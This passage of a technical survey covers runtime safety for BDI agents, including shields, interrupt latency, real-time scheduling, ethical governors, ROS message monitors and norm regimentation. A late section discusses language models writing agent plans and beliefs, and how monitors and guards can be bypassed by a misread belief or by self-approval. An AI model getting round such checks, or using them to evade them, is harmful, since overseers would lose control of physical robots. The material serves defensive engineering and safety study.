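Two agents can also block each other. Suppose two rovers share a narrow corridor. Each rover's plan is to announce a claim to the corridor, drive through and withdraw the claim. A shield on each plan requires that the other rover has no claim. If both rovers announce their claims at the same moment, both plans violate their shields' formulas and are suspended. Each recovery condition requires the other rover to withdraw its claim, but that is the last step of the other rover's suspended plan.

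Failing and retrying can cause a similar problem. In *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems*, the system returns to its last correct state after a violation and may then repeat the step that caused the violation, in an endless loop. To prevent this, the design includes a "disabler" that switches off the bad step until the system has found a good one. The rovers would need something comparable, such as a rule that one of them gives way. Ferrando and Cardoso leave shields shared by several agents to future work.

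### What the monitor has to observe

Ferrando and Cardoso assume that each agent can observe every event that matters to its shields. This assumption is harder to satisfy now than in 2023, when a shield monitored only the steps its own agent was about to take. An agent can miss an event if a message gets lost, or if the user accepts the cinema invitation without telling the assistant.

If `+blocked(15)` goes undetected, the shield doesn't stop the plan, and if `−blocked(15)` goes undetected, the plan stays suspended for no reason. For critical behaviour, the first error is usually worse. A cautious monitor would suspend the plan if any sequence of events compatible with its observations contained a violation, and resume it only when none did. A rover with an unreliable sensor would then stand still much of the time. Ferrando and Cardoso suggest that existing work on monitoring with incomplete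 information could help, for instance by inferring the missing events.

The new shields cover only beliefs and goals, so they don't cover a rover's driving unless the programmer wraps each drive in its own goal.

The evidence for the design is the prototype and the dentist scenario, which has three agents and one interruption. Ferrando and Cardoso report no performance measurements, although the new version requires more checks. For example, if ten shielded plans run in parallel and each produces 50 events (belief changes or goals), the 2023 rules require 500 checks, because each event goes to one shield. Under the new rules, each event goes to all ten shields if all ten plans stay active throughout, which requires 5,000 checks, plus more for any events from other agents.

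### When stopping is dangerous

Jason's *Class suspend*, another documentation page, describes a suspended intention as one that stops running until something resumes it. If a plan has started the wheels and its next step is to stop them, suspending it between those steps leaves the wheels turning. Thangarajah and colleagues let an action finish if it has already started, which is reasonable for sending a message but less so for a long drive. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres in five seconds, about as long as the assistant's plan stayed suspended.

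The formal rules may not stop the plan promptly, because they suspend an intention when one of its goals fails and their traces contain no actions. On this reading, an agent whose plan consists of three drive commands and no subgoals would carry out all three even after an outside event had violated the plan's formula. The prototype is safer here because it checks the shield before each command.

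Some systems must produce an output at every moment. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents shields for hardware of this type that correct a wrong output immediately and change as little as possible. Steering is similar, since a car keeps moving while its steering plan is suspended. The car needs a safe substitute action, such as braking in its lane.

Standing still can be harmful too. In the 2023 example, the rover finds high radiation at waypoint 2, turns back and takes the long route. If it suspended its plan instead, it would stop at waypoint 2 and wait in the radiation for the level to fall. A suspend method could first drive it somewhere safe, but the programmer would have to write that method, and Harland and colleagues assume such methods never fail.

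## Responding to critical events in time

Shields, failure plans and suspension all work through the reasoning cycle, so they act only as fast as the cycle runs. An agent can therefore choose the right response to an obstacle too late to avoid hitting it.

### Where the time goes

Suppose that a rover drives at 1.5 metres a second, that each reasoning cycle takes 0.1 seconds, and that the agent has four intentions under way, one of which is the drive. Eight routine events, such as battery readings, are waiting when an obstacle appears. The programmer has written a plan much like the earlier one for high radiation:

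```
+obstacle <- +avoiding; .drop_intention(drive(_)); stop; !go_round.
```

The interpreter takes events in the order they arrive and runs one step of each intention in turn. The routine events trigger no plans, which keeps the example simple.

| Time | What happens | Distance driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | the obstacle appears just after the agent has read its sensors | 0 m |
| 0.1 s | the next cycle begins, and the warning joins the queue behind eight events | 0.15 m |
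| 0.9 s | the interpreter reaches the warning and chooses the plan | 1.35 m |
| 1.3 s | the four older intentions have had a turn, and the plan records `avoiding` | 1.95 m |
| 1.8 s | they have had another turn, and the plan drops the drive | 2.7 m |
| 2.2 s | the three that remain have had a turn, and the plan sends `stop` | 3.3 m |

Putting `stop` first would save 0.9 seconds, and labelling the plan `atomic` would remove the waits between its steps. Neither change shortens the wait in the queue, so the programmer has to replace the function that selects events with one that takes obstacle warnings first. If the programmer also replaces the function that selects intentions in a similar way and puts `stop` first, the agent sends the command within 0.2 seconds, after travelling at most 30 centimetres.

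Another remedy is to reduce the number of events an agent must process. *ARGO* (Pantoja et al., 2016) adds filters to Jason that discard some perceptions, and shows that this prevents collisions in certain cases. A filter helps only if it keeps the perceptions that matter. *The Requirement Gatherers' Approach to the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest Scenario* (2020) describes a team that ran more reasoning cycles instead. An agent that ran one cycle per simulation step could process only one event per step, so the team let its agents reason independently of the simulation's clock.

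These remedies all depend on short cycles. The selection functions run between steps, so if one step calls a route-finding routine that takes two seconds, even a top-priority warning may wait two seconds. LISA, which handles all waiting events in every cycle, has the same weakness. Izzo and colleagues measure time in reasoning cycles, so a proof that the agent responds in the next cycle doesn't show how many seconds that takes.

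### Stopping an action that has already started

Dennis and Fisher write in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages* that BDI languages generally assume actions are brief. The program usually waits for an action to finish before it processes anything else, although in Jason only the intention that called the action waits. Programmers work around this by writing actions that only start a process. In one of Dennis and Fisher's programs, a spacecraft begins to follow a path to an asteroid, and its plan then waits until the craft is in position. Meanwhile, other intentions can deal with a failed thruster. But if the thrusters fail completely, separate plans have to recognise this, drop the goal and send an abort message, and nothing in the program links those plans to the manoeuvre.

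One proposal is to give each action three conditions, which describe when it has succeeded, when it has finished but failed, and when it is still running and needs to be aborted. The goal pauses while the action runs. If the abort condition becomes true, the agent carries out a paired abort action, and the plan then fails so that the agent can choose again.

In their example, a wheeled robot drives to the point (0, 2), and the action's abort condition is that the robot is moving away from its target. Damaged motors make it curve off course. At (0.5, 1.5) it is 0.707 units from the target, and at the next measurement, at (0.6, 1.6), it is 0.721 units away. This meets the abort condition, so the agent stops the motors and reconsiders the goal. For the rover, the programmer could add `obstacle` to the abort condition of `drive`, which would protect every plan that uses it.

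Dennis and Fisher suggest a default time limit after which any action counts as failed, but their rule for a failed action discards the plan without calling the abort action, on the assumption that the action has ended. If a drive runs past the limit, the agent may start a new plan while the wheels are still turning. A programmer can avoid this by putting the time limit for driving in the abort condition.

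The abort can fail too. In a refined version of the example, it counts as failed if the motors are still running after 0.5 seconds. The agent then detects the failure, but it needs another way to stop.

### A shortcut for critical perceptions

In 2025, Becker, Silvestre, Hübner and Fisher proposed an expedited BDI architecture, in which critical perceptions bypass normal deliberation. A minimal shortcut of this kind could be a short list in which the programmer pairs perceptions with actions, such as an obstacle with `stop`. If a separate process compared each sensor reading with the list every 10 milliseconds, the rover could send `stop` after about 20 milliseconds, however long the event queue was.

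The drive is still one of the agent's intentions, though, so the shortcut must also block further driving until the agent has dealt with the obstacle, and the agent needs a rule for when it may resume. *Physical AI* (2026) generalises this to robots, requiring the part that carries out tasks and the low-level controller to share explicit rules for entering and leaving each mode and for passing on the current state.

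The list also has to stay short, because if the programmer marks forty perceptions as critical, they may compete with one another for the shortcut.

### Deadlines and processor budgets

A shortcut reduces the delay for selected events but doesn't by itself guarantee a limit on it. In real-time systems, a correct result that arrives late can count as a failure, so engineers guarantee limits by scheduling processor time. Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues (2020) build this scheduling into the agent's reasoning cycle in *RT-BDI*.

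A task that needs C units of processor time every T units uses a share C/T of the processor. For a task that doesn't repeat regularly, the designer reserves a budget, so that it can't take time from the others. Alzetta and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner as their example:

| Task | Processor time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| check for obstacles | 1 unit in every 5 | 20% |
| check the battery | 1 in every 10 | 10% |
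| move one step | 2 in every 5 | 40% |
| switch the vacuum on or off | budget of 1 in every 10 | 10% |
| calculate a path | budget of 5 in every 20 | 25% |

Before the agent adopts a plan, it tests whether the plan fits within the processor's capacity. The bathroom-cleaning plan runs the last three tasks one at a time, so only the largest of their shares, 40%, counts toward the total. The two checks bring the total to 70%. The agent always runs the task with the earliest deadline, so every task meets its deadline as long as the total is at most 100%. At time 5, for example, the robot is calculating a path when an obstacle check falls due. The check has the earlier deadline, so the processor runs it first and then returns to the path.

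Unlike Jason's default rotation, this limits how long the robot can take to detect an obstacle. If an obstacle appears just after a check, the next check's period begins within 5 units and the check finishes within another 5, so the robot detects the obstacle within about 10 units.

Adopting an emergency plan is less certain. When several new goals are waiting, the agent chooses the plans that maximise

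```
sum of (priority of the goal × preference for the plan)
```

without exceeding the processor share that is left. Alzetta and colleagues intend the agent to drop the lower-priority goals if there isn't room for all of them, but the formula doesn't ensure this. Suppose that 30% of the processor is free, and that an emergency goal with priority 0.9 needs all of it. Two routine goals with priority 0.6 need 15% each. If all the preferences are 1, the routine goals score 1.2 and the emergency scores 0.9, so the agent chooses the routine goals. A strict ranking by priority would fix the problem.

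The formula also considers only new goals, so it does not remove a running plan to make room. If the vacuum cleaner had to move to avoid an obstacle, the second movement task would bring the total to 110%, and the agent would reject the plan. In Alzetta and colleagues' model, unlike in Jason, a plan's context condition must hold for as long as the plan runs. The movement plan requires that the robot senses no obstacle, so an obstacle should end the movement and free its share. However, they leave the handling of failed plans to future work. A dead sensor also satisfies the movement plan's condition, as it does `not radiation(high)`.

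### Deadlines for whole goals

A vacuum cleaner can meet the deadline for every task and still finish the bathroom too late. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives goals deadlines as well. The agent looks in its library for a plan that can meet the deadline and, if there is none, uses a planning program to make one. A middle layer then checks that the processor can run the plan and monitors the plan's conditions. If a condition fails, the layer aborts the plan and the agent plans again.

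They tested the design in a video game in which robots collect resources. In one run, a robot began an action at time 10 that lasted until time 20, and a player added a second robot at time 15. The agent noticed the second robot at time 20, made a new plan and set both robots to work. If the player had added an obstacle instead, the agent would have responded just as late, because the simulator lets it respond to outside events only after all its scheduled tasks have finished.

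In another run, the planner found a plan that reached the goal in 600 time units and met every deadline. But the plan required several robots to act at once, and at the fourth step their combined demand exceeded the processor's capacity, so the agent could not schedule it. The agent found the problem before the deadline passed, which is useful, but it then needed another plan.

The log records the discovery of the second robot, the new plan and the first new actions all at time 20. Traldi and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule ignores the time spent on planning and on the reasoning cycle, and Alzetta and colleagues also leave out reasoning time. Neither design yet guarantees how soon an agent responds to a new event, because both omit delays that held up the rover's obstacle warning.

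*Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (2023) reduces the wait for a planner by letting an agent act on part of a plan while the planner computes the rest, and by letting the agent interrupt a running plan. An agent that starts early may take an irreversible step before discovering that the plan can't reach its goal. The demonstration again uses robots that collect resources. *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery* describes the use of BDI in robotics as mostly confined to simulation, and a simulation can leave out delays that a physical robot would have.

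### What the interpreter takes on trust

An interpreter can enforce priorities, interrupt a task, and reject a plan that doesn't fit the schedule. But it depends on the designer for execution times, and Alzetta and colleagues assumed theirs. If moving one step takes 3 units instead of 2, the vacuum cleaner's total rises from 70% to 90% and the schedule still works. At 4 units the total is 110%, and tasks start to miss their deadlines. The obstacle check could be one of the late tasks, because the rule orders tasks by deadline, not importance.

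Average response times cannot establish that an agent will respond in time, because one slow cycle can cause a collision. Engineers can estimate the worst case by analysing the code or measuring its running time. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports that the gap between the average and worst stopping times stayed within 65% over 10,000 measured cycles. Even if those cycles were a random sample of real conditions, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 cycles in 10,000 are slower than the slowest one measured. At ten cycles a second, that still allows a slower cycle every five or six minutes on average.

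A BDI agent's response time may have no upper bound. In Jason, context conditions can use Prolog-like rules, which may take any amount of time to evaluate. An interpreter can guarantee a response within a fixed time only if it restricts those conditions, cuts off their evaluation, or handles critical events outside the normal cycle.

### Limiting the damage before finding the cause

The programmer also has to supply the emergency response, often without knowing which fault will trigger it. If a rover's motor overheats, the cause could be a worn bearing, a heavy load or a blocked vent. Slowing down helps in all three cases, and the agent can look for the cause afterwards.

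Faccin and Nunes (2017), in *Modelling and Reasoning about Remediation Actions in BDI Agents*, build this sequence into the reasoning cycle. The programmer lists the possible causes of each problem and states which resources, such as processing time, each plan needs. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It excludes plans that exceed the limits set for the goal, and picks the best of the rest according to its preferences about resources. The choice may be a remediation plan, which deals only with the effect.
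2. If so, it looks up the possible causes. For each one whose status it doesn't know, it adopts a goal to find out.
3. It adopts a goal to remove each cause it has found.
4. It treats the problem as solved only when it has dealt with both the effect and its causes.

Step 4 keeps the rover from treating a cooler motor as a repaired one. But step 1 doesn't necessarily favour the quickest plan. If replacing the bearing used less memory than slowing down, an agent that prioritised saving memory would try replacing the bearing first. The programmer can prevent this by limiting the time a plan may take, which again requires an estimate for each plan.

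Faccin and Nunes rebuilt an existing program that protects computer networks. *Remediating critical cause-effect situations with an extended BDI architecture* (2018) reports that the new version reproduced the original behaviour with less development effort and no loss of performance. This is decent evidence that the sequence belongs in reusable code. It doesn't show that an agent can meet a deadline in an emergency, because the problem still enters the agent's normal cycle and could wait behind eight battery readings.

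### False alarms

A faster response leaves less time to check whether the danger is real. Suppose the rover's obstacle sensor takes ten readings a second and, when the path is clear, gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 readings. If the rover stops at every alarm, it will stop unnecessarily about once every 2.8 hours. In a radioactive corridor, each stop adds to the rover's exposure, and on a road, a car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a crash behind it.

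Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the rate to about one false stop in 32 years if sensor errors were independent. They rarely are, because a reflection that causes one false alarm is likely to cause another a tenth of a second later. The rover would also respond more slowly to real obstacles. Waiting for the second reading adds 0.1 seconds, in which the rover travels 15 centimetres, and either reading may miss the obstacle. If the sensor detects an obstacle in 90% of readings, the first two readings both detect it only 81% of the time.

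*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) argues that robots need to balance the accuracy of perception against its speed. How long a robot can take to check depends on its speed and stopping distance. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) considers a car that processes ten images a second and fails to see an object. The car keeps moving until a monitor detects the error, and if that takes too long, even full braking can't prevent a collision.

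The rover could respond in stages. It could slow down on the first alarm, since this does little harm and is easy to reverse, and stop on the second. It could wait for stronger evidence before abandoning the inspection or injecting sealant into a barrel.

Repeated false alarms can also keep an agent from doing anything else. *Physical AI* warns that a robot that only reacts may go round in circles, get trapped or sacrifice a long-term goal. A processor budget for alarms, like the one for calculating paths, would leave time for other tasks. But if false alarms used up the budget, a real alarm would have to wait for the next period. The designer therefore has to make the budget large enough for the worst burst of alarms the agent is likely to meet.

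## Independent safety components and the division of responsibility

Plan guards, shields and priority rules run inside the agent program or its interpreter. If the interpreter hangs, they stop working too, and the rover's wheels may keep turning. A separate safety component sits between the agent and the motors and checks each command. Some of these components can only block a command, while others, known as governors, can also replace it with a safer one.

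### A governor that chooses a safer task

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that vetoes any plan that breaks ethical constraints. A veto doesn't help when the danger comes from doing nothing, so Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a governor that can also propose tasks (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*).

They tested it with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot had the governor, and the other stood in for a human. The arena contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. In one trial, the "human" walked towards A while the robot's own goal was to walk to B. The governor worked as follows:

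1. It simulated the two tasks that the robot's controller had proposed, walking to A and walking to B. It assumed that the human would walk in a straight line and would stop if the robot came within half a metre.
2. In both simulations the human came closer to A than a threshold of 1.5 metres. The governor therefore generated three more tasks, each of which was to intercept the human at a different point on the predicted path.
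3. It simulated these tasks too.
4. It compared all five and sent the best one to the software that moves the robot.

| Task | Human's closest distance to A | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| walk to A | below the threshold | rejected |
| walk to B | below the threshold | rejected |
| intercept at the earliest possible point | above the threshold | chosen |
| intercept further along | above the threshold | rejected, because the robot itself would be closer to A |
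| intercept further still | below the threshold | rejected |

The rules for comparing tasks follow Asimov's laws of robotics, which Bremner and colleagues chose as a familiar example but do not recommend for real robots. The human's safety comes first, then obedience to human orders, then the robot's own safety. Distances above the threshold count as equally safe, so the governor in effect compares min(distance, threshold) for each task. It moves on to the next rule only if two tasks tie.

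The robot intercepted the human, who stopped, and the robot then walked on to B. The simulation had misjudged the travel times, so the robot arrived from the side, but it still reached the human because it recalculated about once a second.

However, the "human" in the trial moved at only 2 centimetres a second and would have needed 25 seconds to cross the half metre between the threshold and the danger zone. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cross it in under 0.4 seconds, before the governor had recalculated. A person might also walk around the robot. Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial per experiment, which shows that the design can work but not how often it would.

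Tests of an earlier governor give some idea of how often such governors succeed. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that a small robot with this governor saved a single "human" from a hole in every run. With two to protect, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Replacing a command can also invalidate the rest of a BDI agent's plan. If a rover's plan sends it to waypoint 3 but the governor sends it to waypoint 4, the plan's next step may still depend on the rover being at waypoint 3. The governor should report the original command as failed so that the agent can run a failure plan.

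### What the proofs about governors cover

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the earlier governor for the model checker AJPF and tested it on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between a human and the robot. In that model, one of the two humans fell into the hole 72% of the time.

They then checked the governor alone, without a grid. The checker covered every combination of four possible bad outcomes for each of the four actions the governor could choose, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations in all. The governor chose an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. Its choices were therefore correct, even though the human in the grid usually fell. But like a BDI safety shield, this governor looks only one action ahead, so it can reach the same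 kind of dead end.

Bremner and colleagues verified the decision rules of their newer governor in the same way. With two tasks to compare, each property took less than a minute to verify. With three tasks, they stopped the search after a week. They then assumed that if x is safer than y and y is safer than z, then x is safer than z. With this assumption, each property took between 64 and 76 hours.

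The governor in the trial compared five tasks, and a result about pairs of tasks extends to that case without a search. The governor selects a task only if it beats every other task in a one-to-one comparison, so the result holds for any number of tasks. The comparisons are consistent because they are between numbers, so a best task always exists if there are no exact ties.

All these proofs take the simulator's predictions as given and depend on someone writing the property correctly. Bremner and colleagues describe their first property as saying that the governor never picks the task that is worse for the human, but under their own definition of the comparison symbol, the printed formula forbids the task that is better for the human. This is probably a misprint, since a working governor would violate that formula at once. But the same mistake in a monitor on a real robot would block the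 safe commands.

### Monitoring messages between components

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages. The ROSMonitoring tool inserts a monitor between these programs. The monitor sends each message to another program, the oracle, which checks it against a formal property. According to *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024), the monitor can either log a violation and let the message through with a warning, or filter the message out, which is the only option that stops a dangerous command.

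Blocking a message doesn't always stop the robot, though. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extend the tool to long-running tasks such as driving to a waypoint. The monitor can reject a task before it reaches the driving software. Once the software has accepted the task, blocking its progress reports would leave the robot driving, so the monitor has to send a cancellation.

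They tested this in simulation on a wheeled robot with an arm. One software package drives the base and another moves the arm, and neither knows what the other is doing. The monitor enforced three properties:

```
G (nav_request          → arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry)
G (arm_request          → ¬navigation_active)
G (gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active)
```

In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box and was two metres into a five-metre drive when it received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and reached its destination. Paltrinieri and Ferrando didn't have to change either package.

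The three formulas allow the robot to drive while its arm is unfolding. Suppose the arm starts to unfold just before someone asks the robot to drive. The arm request is allowed because the robot isn't driving yet, and the drive request is allowed because the arm has barely moved and still counts as stowed. To prevent this, the first formula would also have to require that no arm movement is in progress.

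In a benchmark of 400 very short tasks, the monitor increased the total time from 0.88 to 8.77 seconds, adding about 20 milliseconds per task. That delay matters little for a 30-second drive, but the benchmark ran one task at a time, with an oracle that approved everything. All messages from one monitor share a single connection to the oracle, so an urgent message might have to wait.

Requests to cancel a task pass through the monitor too. If the oracle hung, it could delay an operator's command to stop, so a rover also needs an emergency stop that bypasses the monitor.

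Someone also has to turn the safety requirements into formulas. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a spacecraft project in which engineers translated the requirements by hand for ROSMonitoring. The paper's tool automatically generates monitors from structured requirements, which removes one source of error, but those monitors cannot filter messages.

### Preventing a forbidden act or punishing it

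When several agents work together, their platform can impose norms, which are rules about what agents must or must not do. Under *regimentation*, the platform makes a forbidden act impossible. Under *enforcement*, an agent can still break the rule, but the platform detects the violation and applies a sanction.

The two rovers from the earlier example share a narrow corridor, under a rule that only one may enter at a time. The platform could regiment this rule by opening the corridor door only for the rover that holds the permit. It could instead enforce the rule by leaving the door open and giving fewer jobs to any rover that enters without a permit.

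There is a strong case for regimentation when hazards are serious, because a sanction is applied only after the harm, such as a collision, has occurred. A sanction also works only if the agent's program takes it into account. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* notes that JaCaMo notifies an agent of a new obligation by posting an event but gives it no way of reasoning about norms. If the programmer hasn't written a plan for that event, the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

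Other BDI designs let an agent weigh up whether to break a norm. An agent that maximises expected benefit will do so whenever

```
benefit of breaking the rule > chance of detection × size of the sanction
```

If entering early is worth 10 points and the platform catches half of all violations, the sanction has to exceed 20 points. The platform's designer therefore has to know how much the agent values everything it might gain.

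Regimentation has its own danger, because the designer has to foresee every situation in which breaking the rule would be right. If the rover has no permit and a fire starts behind it, the corridor may be its only way out, and a locked door would trap it. A platform can also regiment only what it controls, so it can lock a door but can't stop a rover from driving through an open one.

A reasonable division is to regiment acts that could cause irreversible harm, with an override for a human operator, and to use sanctions for matters such as late reports.

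### Five places to put one safeguard

The hazard in this table is a rover that drives on after a high radiation reading.

| | Guards in plans | Safety shield | Interpreter shortcut | Regimented norm | Separate monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the requirement? | the plans' programmer | the plans' programmer | the plans' programmer | the platform's designer | a safety engineer |
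| Who can forget it? | the programmer, at every step | the programmer, at every annotation | the programmer, once | the designer, once | the engineer, or an installer who leaves a way around the monitor |
| What does it observe? | the agent's beliefs | events in the agent's plans | sensor readings | requests to the platform | commands, and any sensor connected to it |
| What can it stop? | the next step of that plan | the next step of a shielded plan | driving, if it also blocks later commands | acts that need the platform's permission | any command that passes through it |
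| What must be trusted? | every guard, the beliefs and the interpreter | the formula, the beliefs and the interpreter | the list of critical readings and the process that checks it | the rule and the platform | the formula, the monitor's sensor and its link to the motors |
| Can one fault disable both agent and safeguard? | yes | yes | yes, if they share a sensor or processor | yes, if they share a computer | only if they share a part or a mistaken assumption |

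Proof isn't in the table because it stops nothing while the rover is running, but it can support any of the five.

The last row is the main argument for a separate monitor. Suppose the agent wrongly drives on in one out of 1,000 encounters with high radiation, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both fail together once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of the agent's errors come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, both fail about once in 10,000 encounters, or 100 times as often.

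Putting the monitor in a separate program doesn't make it independent in this sense. In Bremner and colleagues' experiments, the robot navigated with the same four-camera tracking system that supplied data to the governor's simulations, so a camera fault could have given both wrong data. Similarly, a governor written as a Jason agent may share an interpreter with the agent it supervises.

A drawback of independence is that a separate monitor usually has no information about the agent's reasons for acting. If it rejects every drive command while radiation is high, it will also reject commands to retreat. The safety engineer therefore has to define which moves count as a retreat, although the agent's programmer probably knows the routes better.

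### When a language model writes the plans

A language model could write new plans for a running BDI agent, or turn reports and images into beliefs. Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that such a model should only propose beliefs and plans, while the surrounding software decides whether to adopt them and monitors the plans' execution.

Nowaczyk's example is an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of autonomous vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the model suggests a cause and a response. Separate components check the proposal against known hazards, validate each command and run a simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, a supervisor may authorise a reversible reduction in the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a human. Nowaczyk gives a design argument without measurements, so the paper doesn't show how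 often the checks would catch a bad plan.

The safeguards differ in how well they survive a changing plan library:

| Guarantee | What happens when the model adds a plan |
| --- | --- |
| a model-checking result for the whole program | it no longer applies until someone checks the new program |
| a shield attached to each plan | the new plan has no shield unless the software adds one |
| a precondition on each action | it still holds if the new plan can use only the checked actions |
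| a proof about how a governor chooses | it still holds, but the simulator must be able to predict the new task's effects |
| a monitor on motor commands | it still works for the hazards in its formula |
| a limit on response time | it still holds if alarms don't have to wait for the model |

Preconditions on actions still work well when a language model assembles the plans. The earlier proof about the rover's camera shutter holds for its four actions in any order, so it also covers any plan built from them.

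That proof fails if the model can write the beliefs that the conditions test. Suppose that it misreads a maintenance log and adds the belief `shutter_closed`. The rover would then enter the cell with the shutter open. Jason records where each belief came from, so a programmer can insist on a sensor reading:

```
+!go_in : shutter_closed[source(percept)] <- enter_cell.
```

This guard protects only one plan. A generated plan could call `enter_cell` directly, so the check has to be in the software that carries out the action.

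A language model could replace the robot's task planner without affecting the proofs about Bremner and colleagues' governor, because those proofs do not depend on where the proposed tasks come from. But the governor's simulator handles only walking to a point, so it could not evaluate a proposal to pick up a barrel.

Generated plans are also more likely to expose gaps in a monitor's formulas. A human programmer might always make the robot wait for its arm to stop before driving, so the gap in Paltrinieri and Ferrando's formulas would never matter, but a language model might leave out the wait.

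*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes recent governor designs that combine learned risk assessment with explicit rules about obligations. If the same model writes the plan and assesses its risk, one misreading of a radiation gauge could lead it to write a dangerous plan and then approve it.

### Who is responsible for the safeguard

Safety law generally assigns duties to organisations according to their role, not according to where a safeguard sits in the software. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, puts the main duty on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks and show that the machine meets the safety requirements.

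The regulation also covers software that a company sells separately to perform a safety function. A company that sells a governor for mobile robots would therefore probably have a manufacturer's duties for it. The developers of a general-purpose interpreter such as Jason probably would not have these duties, because they don't offer it as a safety component. A robot manufacturer that relied on Jason to keep people safe would itself have to justify that choice.

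In nuclear safety, the operator bears more of the responsibility. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles, the organisation licensed to run a facility has the prime responsibility for safety and can't delegate it. A nuclear plant operator that bought a rover with a certified governor would still have to show that using it there was safe.

Plans that change after delivery make it less clear who is responsible. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the parts the change affects. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A factory that added a language model to write new driving plans might therefore become responsible for the result, but the manufacturer would probably remain responsible if it had sold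 the robot with that feature.

Bremner and colleagues' governor keeps a log, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, of positions, simulated options, scores and the rules it applied. After an accident, investigators can use the log to find out whether a sensor, a prediction or a rule was wrong, each of which may be the work of a different company. Bremner and colleagues want outside investigators to have access to these logs, because vehicle manufacturers have so far let only their own experts see similar data.

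Sometimes the log will show no malfunction. In one of the trials, a human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object, and the governor allowed this because obedience ranked above the robot's own safety. If the robot had been damaged, whoever gave the command or chose the order of the rules would have been responsible.
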